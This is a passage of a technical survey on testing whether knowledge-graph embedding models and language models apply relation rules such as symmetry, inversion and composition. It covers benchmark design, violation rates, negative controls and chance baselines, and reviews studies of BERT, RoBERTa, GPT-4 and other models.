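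| R-GCN | 92.8 | 84.3 | 84.5 | 73.6 | 85.9 | 85.3 | 86.6 |
| AnyBURL | 96.0 | 93.9 | 91.8 | 91.7 | 88.2 | 86.4 | 67.8 |
| RuleN | 98.0 | 86.0 | 85.3 | 86.5 | 80.2 | 84.8 | 69.6 |

The triangle rule has three premises that link three entities, and the diamond rule has four premises that link four.

The algebra predicts some of these results. TransE, which can't represent symmetry, does slightly worse than guessing on it, and DistMult and ComplEx are the weakest systems on composition. DistMult scores 97.5% on symmetry, but the negatives in this test use only relations that the benchmark has made symmetric, so the test can't show whether DistMult would wrongly reverse a relation like "parent of".

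Some models also scored well on rules they cannot represent. On the WordNet version, TransE scored 98.8% on symmetry and DistMult scored 95.4% on composition. TransE probably did well because training pulls the entities in a symmetric relation close together. That is enough to tell linked words from unlinked ones, but not to pick out the right word among close neighbours, and TransE's MRR for entities was only 0.31, half of RotatE's 0.62.

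RotatE can't represent hierarchy, such as the rule that every father is a parent, yet it scored 91.9% on Freebase and 98.8% on WordNet. Liu and colleagues suggest that it gave "father of" and "parent of" the same numbers. It would then correctly accept that every father is a parent, but also wrongly accept that every parent is a father. The negatives are altered versions of the conclusion, here "parent of" triples, so they aren't designed to catch the second error.

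The choice of negatives had a large effect on the scores. On intersection, the average AUC of the eight systems was 96% with random negatives and 85.6% with negatives from shortened rules. TransE's AUC fell from 98.9% to 87.1%. The choice of measure also mattered. RotatE scored 88.1% on composition, but its MRR was only 0.16 when it had to rank the right entity against the other candidates.

The best evidence that systems learn over-broad rules comes from AnyBURL and RuleN, because anyone can read the rules they produce. Neither can express a triangle rule in full. Liu and colleagues deleted premises from the benchmark's triangle rules and checked whether the shortened versions followed from the rules the two systems had learned. For AnyBURL, 99.5% of them did, and for RuleN, 89.5%. The systems had in effect learned that every parent is a mother. Over-broad rules also let in false triples.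 On the diamond rule, AnyBURL accepted 99.9% of the true test triples, but only 58% of the triples it accepted were true. Neither system uses negative examples in training, so nothing in training favored the longer rule.

### High accuracy without a rule

Even a well-designed test covers only the graph that the researchers use. In *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024) set a stricter standard. They call a rule sound for a system if the system predicts the conclusion whenever the premises are present, whatever else the graph contains. They trained R-GCN on benchmarks made with Liu and colleagues' method, including one designed to make a hierarchy rule as easy as possible to learn. R-GCN reached 99.66% accuracy on that benchmark, but they proved that no rule at all was sound for the system.

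The proof relies on R-GCN summing contributions from an entity's neighbours, and on some of those contributions being negative. Adding enough triples of the right kind to the graph brings the total below the threshold, and the system stops predicting the conclusion even though the premises are still there. This is a strict standard, since a graph that causes the failure may never occur in practice. But the proof shows that a system can be almost perfectly accurate without having learned any rule that always holds.

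Morris and colleagues also trained a version without negative weights, so that extra triples could never cancel a conclusion. On the WordNet symmetry benchmark, this version reached 100% accuracy, and every symmetry rule was sound for it. But it can't learn a rule with an "unless" clause, and on a benchmark that mixed such rules with ordinary ones, its accuracy was 67%, compared with 89% for the normal R-GCN.

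### Rules with little evidence

More recently, researchers have studied rules that have only a few examples in a graph. Kim and Kim counted 5,873 composition rules with at least one complete example in FB15k-237. About 26% had exactly one example and 65% had ten or fewer. In models such as RotatE, whether a rule holds depends only on the numbers that represent the relations, so a single example that fits perfectly makes the rule hold for every entity in the graph.

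To measure the harm of applying rules too widely, Kim and Kim selected test queries for which some rule with premises in the training set points to a wrong answer. A system that applies the rule everywhere should rank that answer too high. Their model, PogRE, applies a rule universally only after many examples, and it had a higher MRR on these queries than TransE, RotatE and two newer models. However, an answer counts as wrong if the graph lacks it, so some "wrong" answers may be true. PogRE also relies only on the number of examples, so it can miss a universal rule that is rare in the graph.

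Most new rule-learning systems, such as *SLogic* (2025), are still tested on the standard task. *Generating Graph-Like Logical Rules for Knowledge Graph Reasoning via Diffusion Models* (2026) introduces a system that learns rules with several conditions that must hold together, instead of a single chain, and evaluates it by completion scores on six benchmarks. The extra conditions helped most on graphs such as FB15k-237, where a chain often leaves several candidates. This suggests that narrower rules predict better, but a completion score can't confirm that the system found the right conditions.

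### Lessons for any rule test

Researchers testing other systems, including language models, also need to control the training data, or at least know what it contains. On FB15k, a program that looked up reversed triples in the training data scored about as well as the best models of its day.

The system also needs the premises. If it was never given the fact that Lena is Tom's parent, its failure to name Ruth as his grandparent doesn't show whether it has learned composition.

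Finally, the test needs false triples that an over-broad rule would accept. For the symmetry of "married to", these should include reversed triples from relations that are not symmetric, such as (Lena, parent of, Ruth) when Ruth is Lena's parent. Without them, DistMult would get a perfect score even though it treats every relation as symmetric.

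## How is a rule turned into a consistency test for a language model?

To test a language model on a rule, a tester asks it one question for each premise and one for the conclusion. The tester chooses a relation, draws entities, writes the premises and conclusion as questions, asks each question in a separate conversation, parses the answers and scores them. Three examples will illustrate all of these steps.

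| | Symmetry | Inversion | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | If x borders y, then y borders x | If x is a parent of y, then y is a child of x | If x is a parent of y and y is a parent of z, then x is a grandparent of z |
| Entities | Peru and Chile | Marie Curie and her daughter Irène Joliot-Curie | The same two and Irène's daughter, Hélène Langevin-Joliot |
| Premises | Does Peru border Chile? | Was Marie a parent of Irène? | Was Marie a parent of Irène? Was Irène a parent of Hélène? |
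| Conclusion | Does Chile border Peru? | Was Irène a child of Marie? | Was Marie a grandparent of Hélène? |

The table uses first names to save space, but a real test would give full names.

### Choosing relations and entities

The tester first has to check that the rule holds for the chosen relation. "Borders" is symmetric because two neighboring countries share the same border. "Parent of" and "child of" are inverses as long as "child" means a son or daughter of any age. The rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent works if the questions treat adoptive and biological parents alike. These conditions are easy to overlook because everyday words often have more meanings than the relation in a triple.

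This check is still needed when a relation looks symmetric in a graph. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) examined GPTKB, a graph of facts supplied by the language model GPT-4.1. In that graph, "founder" and "author" appeared to be symmetric because an automatic step had merged relations such as "founder" and "founder of". A symmetry test based on "founder" would mark a model's answer as wrong if it correctly said that a company did not found its founder.

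Next, the tester picks entities for which the premises are true. In a test of in-weights knowledge, the model should have had a fair chance to learn those premises. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) used BEAR, a set of 7,731 Wikidata facts about 60 relations, focused on those common enough to appear in training text beyond Wikipedia. Invented names work better for in-context tests.

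Each name must also refer to only one thing. In *Evaluating Semantic Relation Knowledge through Bidirectional Relation Prediction from Gloss Pairs*, Cao, Nohejl and Yanaka (2026) point out that "day" can mean the hours of daylight, which makes it the opposite of "night", or a 24-hour period, of which night is a part. They therefore gave models pairs of dictionary definitions instead of words and asked how the two meanings were related, presenting each pair in both orders.

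### Writing and asking the questions

Testers usually write a template, such as "Does [x] border [y]?", and fill in the names, but one template can't serve every relation. *Drowzee* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), an automatic system that tests models on facts from sources such as Wikipedia, chooses templates by grammatical type. For relations that are noun phrases, one template produces a question about whether the subject and object "share" the relation. Applied mechanically to (Barack Obama, place of birth, Honolulu), it would produce a question about whether Obama and Honolulu share a place of birth, rather than whether Obama was born in Honolulu. *Drowzee* also has custom templates for awkward relations and uses a language model to polish the wording.

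Language models can introduce errors when they turn triples into sentences. *OMNIA* (2026) reports that a model changed the meaning of 38 out of 500 triples, about 8%. Explicitly instructing it to keep each triple as it was, true or not, removed the errors. These errors matter most for deliberately false statements, because a model that corrects one changes the right answer to the resulting question from "no" to "yes".

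The tester then asks each question in a separate conversation. If the model has just written that Peru borders Chile, that sentence is part of its input for the next question, and the model can give a consistent answer by copying it. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, and Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, both sent every question as a separate request.

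Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had models fill in a grid of the time relations between all the events in a story. To be consistent, a model that wrote that the wedding came before the trip also had to write, elsewhere in the grid, that the trip came after the wedding. Depending on the model, between 0.3% and 37.6% of the pairs answered in both directions broke this rule. The lowest rates may partly reflect copying from one half of the grid to the other.

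Many models choose their words partly at random, so they can give different answers to the same question. Asking some questions twice in identical words shows how much disagreement comes from this randomness alone.

### From answers to a violation rate

Parsing sorts the replies into yes, no and undecided. This is easy when the model follows an instruction to reply in one word. In Braun's study, 99.4% of the replies to yes/no questions were only "yes" or "no". Longer outputs are harder to parse. Sakhawat and colleagues discarded every grid row with the wrong number of symbols, which left their best model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with usable answers for only 60% of pairs. A less strict parser raised this to 84%. It also raised the model's accuracy from well below what always answering "before" would achieve to about the same level.

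Suppose a model gives these replies to the three examples:

| Rule | Premises | Conclusion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | "Yes." | "No." | Violation |
| Inversion | "Yes." | "She was Marie's elder daughter." | No violation, since the reply amounts to yes |
| Composition | "Yes." and "No." | "No." | Not counted, since the model rejected a premise |

The violation rate is the fraction of cases in which the model rejects the conclusion, among those in which it accepts every premise. Two cases count here and one is a violation, so the rate is 50%. The composition case does not count because the model denies that Irène was Hélène's mother, so the rule does not require it to accept that Marie was Hélène's grandmother.

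Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, call this the conditional violation rate and compare it with a global rate, which divides the number of violations by all cases. A model can lower its global rate just by accepting few premises. If it accepts 50 premises out of 1,000 and then rejects 40 of the conclusions, its global rate is 4% but its conditional rate is 80%. *BeliefBank* (2021) also uses the conditional rate but subtracts it from one to get a consistency score.

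Li, Gupta and colleagues found a large gap between the two rates in a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence contradicts another. Contradiction is symmetric, but the model's judgements for the two orders conflicted for 18% of all sentence pairs, and for 60% of the pairs in which it predicted a contradiction in at least one order. The 60% rate treats symmetry as an equivalence and counts each pair once. Counting each predicted contradiction as a separate premise gives a rate of about 42%, because a pair with contradictions predicted in both orders then counts as two cases that satisfy the rule.

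Calculating the rate only over premises the model accepts has two drawbacks. Different models may accept different premises, so their rates may describe different facts. The rate is also imprecise when the model accepts few premises. With 100 accepted premises and a true rate of 10%, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way. Testers should therefore publish the number of accepted premises along with the rate.

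If the tester knows the right answers, it helps to report accuracy too. Cao, Nohejl and Yanaka did this for pairs such as "bird" and "animal", where one term is more general than the other. Without worked examples, 17 models on average answered 22% of pairs correctly in both orders and 39% in only one. For another 13%, both answers were wrong but consistent with each other, so these pairs would pass a test of consistency alone.

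### Negative controls

A model can get a violation rate of zero by answering "yes" to everything. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct a premise and asked whether a second statement followed from it or contradicted it. The model almost always answered that it followed. It scored 99.7% on symmetry and 100% on transitivity, but 0% on items labelled as contradictions, such as "Alice is married to Bob" followed by "Alice is married to Alice". Of the 18 model variants they tested, all fairly small, 12 detected fewer than 1% of the contradictions.

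Negative controls catch this. They resemble rule instances, but the right answer to the last question is "no":

- **Symmetry:** Is Peru larger than Chile? Is Chile larger than Peru?
- **Inversion:** Was Marie a parent of Irène? Was Marie a child of Irène?
- **Composition:** Was Marie a parent of Irène? Was Irène a parent of Hélène? Was Marie a parent of Hélène?

The tester can then take the controls whose premises the model accepts and calculate the share in which it also accepts the false conclusion. This share is the over-application rate, and it is 100% for a model that always answers "yes". If a model always answers "no", both this rate and the violation rate are undefined.

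A control's conclusion has to be false, not just unsupported. Yuan and Vlachos also use items in which Alice is next to Bob and Bob is next to Charlie, and label "Alice is next to Charlie" a contradiction, but three people standing in a triangle can all be next to each other. The statement neither follows from the premises nor contradicts them, so the model would need a third option, such as "can't tell".

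### How much disagreement to expect by chance

Ordinary mistakes also produce violations. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, its mistakes are independent, and all the statements in the test are true. Its answers to a symmetric pair disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens in 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of cases. For composition, the model accepts both premises in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases. It rejects the conclusion in 10% of those cases, so the violation rate is 10%.

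The 18% for symmetry is the share of all pairs on which the model's two answers disagree, in either direction. The 10% for composition is the share of cases with accepted premises in which the model rejects the conclusion. Measured the second way, symmetry's violation rate is also 10%, so the two figures don't show that symmetry is harder than composition.

A model's mistakes in the two orders need not be independent. If it is 90% accurate in each order, the share of pairs on which its answers disagree can range from 0%, if the mistakes always fall on the same pairs, to 20%, if they never do. Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz (2022), in *BECEL*, a benchmark for the consistency of language models, illustrate the upper extreme with a model that is 80% accurate in each order but inconsistent on 40% of pairs, compared with 32% if the mistakes were independent.

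Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2025) report results in *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* that show why the baseline is useful. They paired true triples with false ones that had a different tail, put related triples in the prompt, and called a model consistent on a pair if it accepted exactly one of the two. Llama2-13B was right 90% of the time on Freebase facts and consistent on 81% of pairs. That is close to the 82% expected if its mistakes were independent, so its consistency score added little information beyond its accuracy.

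Llama2-7B was right 71% of the time on facts from another graph, NELL, but consistent on only 44% of pairs. If its mistakes were independent, it would have been consistent on 59%. A tendency to give both statements in a pair the same answer would explain the difference. In one of the paper's Freebase examples, the model accepts both the true fact and the false one.

The baseline also depends on how difficulty varies across pairs. A model that is always right on half the pairs and 80% accurate on the other half has an average accuracy of 90%. If its mistakes were independent, its answers would conflict on 16% of pairs, compared with 18% for a model that is 90% accurate on every pair. A conflict rate slightly below 18% is therefore weak evidence that a model applies the rule.

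Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, correct consistency scores for chance, using a baseline in which every answer is a coin flip. Two random answers satisfy symmetry in 2 of 4 outcomes. Three satisfy composition in 7 of 8, because only the sequence yes, yes, no breaks the rule. If s is the raw score and c the coin-flip score, the corrected score is (s − c)/(1 − c), so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. A raw score of 95% becomes 0.9 for symmetry but only 0.6 for composition.

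### When the answers are probabilities

A yes/no answer doesn't show how confident the model is, so some testers ask for probabilities. Paleka and colleagues, who test models that forecast future events, list the constraints that logical rules place on these probabilities. Equivalent statements must have equal probabilities, so "Peru borders Chile" must be as probable as "Chile borders Peru", and the same goes for the parent and child statements. If one statement implies another but not the reverse, the conclusion must be at least as probable as the premise.

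For composition, the conclusion must be at least as probable as both premises being true together. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 that Marie was Irène's parent and 0.8 that Irène was Hélène's. The probability that at least one premise is false is then at most 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, so the probability that both are true is at least 0.7. The model must therefore give a probability of at least 0.7 that Marie was Hélène's grandparent. An answer of 0.6 would break the rule, but 0.95 would not, because Marie could also be Hélène's grandparent through another child.

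Under this bound, a yes/no test can also count a violation when the model's probabilities are consistent. If a model gives each of two premises a probability of 0.6, it can reasonably answer "yes" to both, but the conclusion needs a probability of only 0.2. If the model gives the conclusion 0.3 and answers "no", the yes/no test records a violation. The bound gets weaker as chains get longer, and for ten premises at 0.9 each it falls to zero.

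Probabilities vary a little from run to run, so a test needs some tolerance. Paleka and colleagues measure inconsistency by the profit someone could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities. For two equivalent statements with probabilities p and q, the measure is −2 ln(√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q))), and a value of 0.01 or more counts as a failure. Probabilities of 0.50 and 0.60 are borderline, scoring about 0.01, while 0.01 and 0.11 score almost 0.06 because the same gap matters more near 0 or 1.

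The probability that a model assigns to a word differs from the probability that the resulting sentence is true. Richardson and colleagues found that a small model gave "airplane" a probability of only 0.0055 after "A computer is not an". The completed sentence is true, but many other words would also make it true, and the model divides the probability among them. To estimate how likely the model considers a sentence to be true, testers can compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" after a question, or ask the model to state a number.

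### Forms of question

The reverse of "Peru borders Chile" can become a question in at least four ways:

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Yes/no | Does Chile border Peru? |
| Multiple choice | Which of these countries borders Chile: Brazil, Colombia, Ecuador or Peru? |
| Fill in the blank | Chile shares a border with ___. |
| Free answer | Which countries border Chile? |

A yes/no question tests exactly the statement in the rule, but its wording can bias the answer. Braun asked five models about legal texts, either offering two labels, such as "valid" and "void", or asking a yes/no question, such as whether a clause was valid. In English, the yes/no form produced 31% to 203% more answers equivalent to the second label, depending on the model. Four of the five models favoured "no" even when asked whether they disagreed, where "no" meant agreement.

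Small changes in a prompt's wording can also affect accuracy. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted* (2025) found that GPT-3.5's accuracy on maths problems fell from 76% to 49% when "Yes or No" replaced "True or False". The difference almost disappeared when the prompt included an instruction to solve the problem first.

Multiple choice lets a model recognise an answer that it might not recall, and random guessing among four options is right 25% of the time. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared multiple-choice with open-ended answers on 50 questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and found scores 9.2 percentage points higher with multiple choice. If the premise is a multiple-choice question and the conclusion is an open-ended one, an error caused by the change of format can look like inconsistency.

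Filling in a blank suits models that only continue text. Kissling and colleagues put each candidate answer into the sentence and take the version to which the model assigns the highest probability. This avoids parsing, but it always produces an answer, even when the model has not learned the fact. The two directions of a relation may also have different numbers of right answers, since a person dies in one country but many people die in the same country.

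Free answers are the hardest to score. If a model answers "Ecuador" when asked for a country bordering Peru, that answer doesn't rule out Chile as another neighbor. The grading instructions in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) accept aliases and other true answers, and require review when the evidence doesn't settle a case. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) compares free answers with each other and treats "Ecuador" and "Ecuador and Chile" as agreeing unless the question asked for a complete list or a specific number.

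The GPTKB audit shows how much the form of a question can affect the conclusion. It asked GPT-4.1 for the missing spouse in 100 marriages that the graph recorded in only one direction. The model gave the expected name in 9% of cases, no name in 13% and a wrong answer in the rest. The audit concludes that the model can't judge symmetry, but the test doesn't establish this. It used only marriages whose reverse was already missing, and some of the recorded marriages may have been false. Recalling a name is also harder than confirming one, and can be harder in one direction than in the other. Asking "Is B married to A?" would help distinguish a failure to recall the name from a failure to apply symmetry.

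### Refusals and paraphrases

Suppose a model accepts 100 premises, then accepts 70 of the conclusions, rejects 10 and answers "I don't know" to 20. The violation rate is 10%, because "I don't know" does not count as a rejection. Dropping the undecided cases would make it 12.5%, and counting them as failures would make it 30%.

Published tests differ in how they score a model that doesn't give a definite answer. *Drowzee* counts refusals as correct because they are honest. Cao, Nohejl and Yanaka score anything other than one of five permitted digits as wrong. Sakhawat and colleagues leave a pair out of their converse violation rate unless the model answered in both directions. Testers should publish the number of undecided answers whichever method they use, since a model that replied "I don't know" to every conclusion would have a violation rate of zero.

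Rephrasing a question can also change the answer, so Kissling and colleagues use five wordings for each relation and measure how often a model's answer stays the same. A rule test can paraphrase its premises in the same way. If a model's answers disagree for 8% of paraphrases that keep the entities in order and for 9% of reversed pairs, the reversal itself has had little effect. Drowzee also generates questions with the opposite meaning, which should receive the opposite answer, but a model that favours "yes" will tend to answer "yes" to both.

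### Symmetric consistency in BECEL

Jang and colleagues use "symmetric consistency" in a different sense. They define it as f(x, y) = f(y, x), where x and y are two input texts and f is the model's prediction. Their score is the share of pairs for which swapping the texts changes the prediction. For example, a model deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases should give the same answer whichever comes first. A test of relation symmetry instead swaps two entities within a statement and checks whether the model still accepts it.

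BECEL's measure of transitive consistency also differs from the violation rate. It counts only cases in which the model answers both premises correctly, then checks whether it also answers the conclusion correctly. A model that accepts two false premises and rejects their conclusion breaks the rule, but BECEL leaves the case out.

The two senses of symmetry overlap when the task asks about a symmetric relation between texts, such as contradiction. For an asymmetric relation, the prediction should change when the inputs are swapped. In the test by Cao, Nohejl and Yanaka, swapping "bird" and "animal" changes the right label to its inverse. When models got exactly one order of such a pair right, they had given the same label in both orders 68% of the time. BECEL's equation would count those answers as consistent, although together they imply that a bird is a kind of animal and an animal is a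 kind of bird.

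## Can a language model tell which relations are symmetric and which are not?

Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020), in *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, tested whether a language model can learn symmetry, inversion and composition from the facts in its training data. They trained BERT from scratch on synthetic triples so they would know exactly which facts the training data contained, which nobody can be sure of with ordinary text.

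They built a separate training set for each rule, drawing from 5,000 entities and 500 relations with meaningless names such as e14. For symmetry, they picked relations at random and, for each one, wrote facts in both directions, (e, r, f) and (f, r, e), for 800 random pairs of entities. Half of the relations followed the rule, and the other half linked entities at random. They then held out 10% of the implied facts, so that for those pairs the training data contained (e, r, f) but not (f, r, e), and asked BERT to fill the blank in (f, r, ?).

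The premise was in the training data but not in the prompt, so this tests knowledge stored in the model's weights. If a blank had n right answers, the score was the share of the model's top n guesses that were right.

| Rule | Example | Precision on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | Barack is married to Michelle, so Michelle is married to Barack | 98.4% |
| Equivalence | A bird can fly, so a bird is able to fly | 98.3% |
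| Inversion | John loves soccer, so soccer thrills John | 87.2% |
| Implication | A dog is a mammal, so a dog has hair | 80.5% |
| Negation | Jupiter is big, so Jupiter is not small | 20.5% |
| Composition | Leopards are faster than sheep and sheep than snails, so leopards are faster than snails | 0.01% |

Every score on the training facts was above 99.9%. In the table, BERT seems to have learned most of the rules with one premise and failed completely at the rule with two. The composition score is no better than guessing, since a random pick from 5,000 entities is right 0.02% of the time.

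### Every relation becomes symmetric

Kassner and colleagues also tested BERT on relations that linked entities at random, where (e, r, f) gives no reason to believe (f, r, e). Given f and r, BERT still predicted e in close to 100% of cases. It had learned to reverse every triple, whatever the relation, so its good result for symmetry doesn't show that it can tell which relations are symmetric. DistMult also treats every relation as symmetric, but it does so because of its formula, while BERT learned to do so from data.

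The 98.4% result is compatible with this because every held-out fact in the symmetry test was a true reversal. The test had none of the negative examples that Liu and colleagues later required of a rule benchmark, so a model that reversed everything could score almost perfectly.

Kassner and colleagues thought their first experiment had been unfair because the training data contained no evidence that a relation could fail to be symmetric. They added relations with facts of the form (e, r, f) and (f, r, g), where g is never e. This evidence is indirect, because the training data never label (f, r, e) as false. But each time BERT learns to fill the blank in (f, r, ?) with g, it also learns not to fill it with e. BERT memorised these training facts perfectly, but it recognised only 14.9% of held-out cases as non-symmetric and treated the rest as symmetric.

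BERT had the same problem with inversion. Suppose the training data include the fact that Lena is a child of Ruth. BERT would correctly infer that Ruth is a parent of Lena, but it might also predict that Lena is a parent of Ruth and that Ruth is a child of Lena. It had learned to associate the two people with the two relations, but not which person was the parent.

Kassner and colleagues added counter-evidence here too, and precision on the held-out inverse facts fell from 87% to 17%. The family example shows why I would not put much weight on the exact size of that fall.

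The added facts correspond to Lena also being a child of Omar and Ruth also being a parent of Karl. When the test then asks for a child of Ruth, BERT has memorised one correct answer, Karl, and has to infer the other, Lena. A model that had learned inversion perfectly might still rank Karl first, so part of the fall may occur because the question has two right answers.

BERT was similarly unreliable with negation. Kassner and colleagues added attributes that had no opposites, trained BERT on facts about them, and then inserted or removed "not". For 38% of these facts, BERT tended to predict both the statement and its negation.

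They suggest that someone who meets a new verb will probably assume that the order of the names matters, because most English verbs describe relations that are not symmetric. BERT seemed to treat relations as symmetric by default.

Kassner and colleagues used BERT-base, a small model even for 2020, and scaled-down versions of it. They trained these models on one rule at a time, using three-part facts instead of real sentences, and warn that the finding may not hold for much larger training sets. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that small GPT-style models learn symmetry and inversion once enough training data demonstrates them.

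### Why groups helped with composition

Composition requires a model to recall two separate facts and join them. Longer training did not help BERT do this, but grouping the entities did. Kassner and colleagues sorted them into groups of ten and defined relations between whole groups. For example, every plane is faster than every car and every car is faster than every bike, so every plane is faster than every bike. The researchers also added triples stating which entities belonged to the same group. Precision on the held-out conclusions rose above 50% and peaked at 76%.

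They argue that two-step rules become learnable when the entities are part of a rich semantic structure. But BERT may not have needed the two-step rule. Ten planes and ten bikes give 100 conclusions, and about 90 of them are in the training set. If the held-out fact is that plane 3 is faster than bike 7, the training set already shows that plane 3 is faster than most of the other bikes, and that bike 7 belongs with them. BERT could infer the held-out fact from this without using the cars. The 76% therefore shows that BERT could generalise across a group, but not that it had chained the two premises.

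A separate experiment on memory fits this reading. Kassner and colleagues trained a one-layer BERT on more facts than it could store. When each fact appeared once in the training data, the model memorised all the facts that fitted their group's pattern, but only about 80% of the exceptions. When each exception appeared ten times, the model learned the exceptions, but its accuracy on the facts that fitted the pattern dropped to about 90%.

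### What BERT had learned from ordinary text

Kassner and colleagues also tested the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa after normal training on natural text. RoBERTa has the same design as BERT but a revised training method. For each relation, they reported the result from whichever model was more consistent.

| Relation | Rule | Consistent | Consistent and correct | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
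| Shares borders with | Symmetry | 152 | 152 | 2 |
| Is the opposite of | Symmetry | 179 | 170 | 71 |
| Is the capital of / has as its capital | Inversion | 59 | 59 | 1 |
| Is smaller / larger than (countries) | Inversion | 54 | 23 | 99 |
| Is smaller / larger than (planets) | Inversion | 9 | 9 | 36 |

Excellent results on borders and capitals may only mean that the models have read these facts in both directions. A Google search by Kassner and colleagues returned 54,800 hits for the exact phrase "jakarta is the capital of indonesia" and 1,290 for "indonesia's capital is jakarta". A model that has memorised both sentences doesn't need inversion, and we can't tell from its answers whether it used inversion anyway. Kassner and colleagues had turned to synthetic data for this reason.

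The result for opposites is weaker evidence that the models recognize symmetry than it appears. When "is the opposite of" was replaced with "is the same as", the models often gave the same words, so that high was the same as low and low the same as high. The models had learned to associate "high" with "low", and this is enough to pass a symmetry test.

The size comparisons are the most telling, because an article about a country names its neighbours and its capital but doesn't list every smaller country. The models chose between two words to fill the blank in sentences such as "Jupiter is ___ than Mercury". Choosing at random for each order would give consistent answers half the time, but the models were consistent only 35% of the time for countries and 20% for planets. In every inconsistent pair, the model chose the same word in both orders, for example making Brazil smaller than Russia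 and Russia smaller than Brazil. So even after training on natural text, the models often treated an asymmetric relation as if it were symmetric.

### Recalling a fact in both directions

Three years later, *Rethinking Language Models as Symbolic Knowledge Graphs* (Mruthyunjaya et al., 2023) tested five models on nine properties of knowledge graphs. The facts came from T-REx, a set of Wikidata triples matched to Wikipedia text. For symmetry, a model had to name, for example, Bart Simpson as a sibling of Lisa and Lisa as a sibling of Bart. The score compares how often a model gets both directions right with how often it gets at least one right. The table gives results for the models' first answers, in percent. T5 is a Google model that turns one text into another.

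| Model | Symmetry | Asymmetry | Inverse relations | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 11.9 | 7.0 | 18.1 | 20.0 |
| RoBERTa | 8.5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10.0 |
| T5 | 8.3 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-3 | 7.3 | 13.1 | 14.7 | 5.6 |
| GPT-4 | 38.2 | 21.8 | 15.3 | 20.5 |

GPT-4 scored far higher than the other models on symmetry, but BERT beat it on inverse relations and beat GPT-3 on symmetry. Mruthyunjaya and colleagues conclude that larger models are not always better at capturing such properties. This is hard to judge from the scores, because they ignore pairs on which a model gets neither direction right. Suppose one model gets at least one direction right for 10 pairs and both right for 2, while another gets at least one right for 500 pairs and both right for 50. The first scores 20% and the second 10%, although the second gets far more pairs right in both directions.

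The symmetry score also doesn't show whether a model uses symmetry. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the probability that each of two entities elicits the other. A model can score well by memorising one sentence for each direction. Mruthyunjaya and colleagues argue that GPT-4 did not rely purely on memorisation, because the entities in its correct answers were about as popular as those in the benchmark overall. But all the facts came from a collection matched to Wikipedia, so the training text may well have included both directions even for the less popular entities.

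The asymmetry benchmark is also a weak test of whether models treat asymmetric relations as symmetric. One of its relations is "date of birth", which links a person to a date, so the entity types alone rule out the reverse. A relation also counted as asymmetric if at least half of its triples lacked a reverse in the data. In an incomplete graph, a symmetric relation can meet that condition just because editors recorded most of its facts in only one direction.

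### Newer tests with relations of both kinds

A better test mixes symmetric and asymmetric relations. Yuan and Vlachos (2025), in *Capturing Symmetry and Antisymmetry in Language Models through Symmetry-Aware Training Objectives*, built one with 14 Wikidata relations and 400,000 examples. For each example, the model sees a statement and its reversal and has to decide whether the second follows from the first or contradicts it. If a station is part of a railway, the railway is not part of the station, but if Anna is Maria's sibling, Maria is also Anna's sibling.

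RoBERTa scored 48.3%, where guessing gives 50%. A version trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another scored 51.2%, or 56.7% when code numbers replaced the names. After a little extra training, all the methods tested on RoBERTa reached 100%, one of them with only 48 examples. Some of these methods used the rotation from RotatE, because the usual measures of similarity between two vectors give the same value in either order and so can't represent direction.

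Whether a reversal holds depends only on the relation, so a model could score 100% by learning one label for each of the 14 relations, which would not help it with a fifteenth. The low scores before training are weak evidence that the models could not yet tell which relations were symmetric, since Yuan and Vlachos inferred the models' judgements from internal vectors with a simple nearest-neighbour method. They finished the work in December 2023 and tested only RoBERTa and the smaller MiniLM family.

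The best evidence for current models comes from Cao, Nohejl and Yanaka's test with pairs of dictionary definitions, which included two versions of GPT-5.6. The test covers one symmetric relation, antonymy (being opposites), and asymmetric relations such as hypernymy (being a more specific or more general term). On average, the 17 models labelled 50% of the antonym pairs and 22% of the hypernym pairs correctly in both orders. With five worked examples, the averages were 73% for antonyms and 18% for hypernyms.

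Many of the errors on hypernyms look like symmetry applied where it doesn't hold. When a model got only one order of a pair right, it usually gave the same label to both orders. This happened in 68% of such cases without the worked examples and 74% with them, compared with the 25% expected if the wrong answers had been spread evenly across the four wrong labels. When a model's two answers agreed but were both wrong, the most common label was "antonym", which is a symmetric relation.

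Cao, Nohejl and Yanaka take this as a sign that models have limited knowledge of direction. But a fixed preference for one label would produce much the same result. A model that always answered "hypernym" would give the same label for both orders of every hypernym pair and be right in exactly one, whether or not it could distinguish symmetric relations from asymmetric ones.

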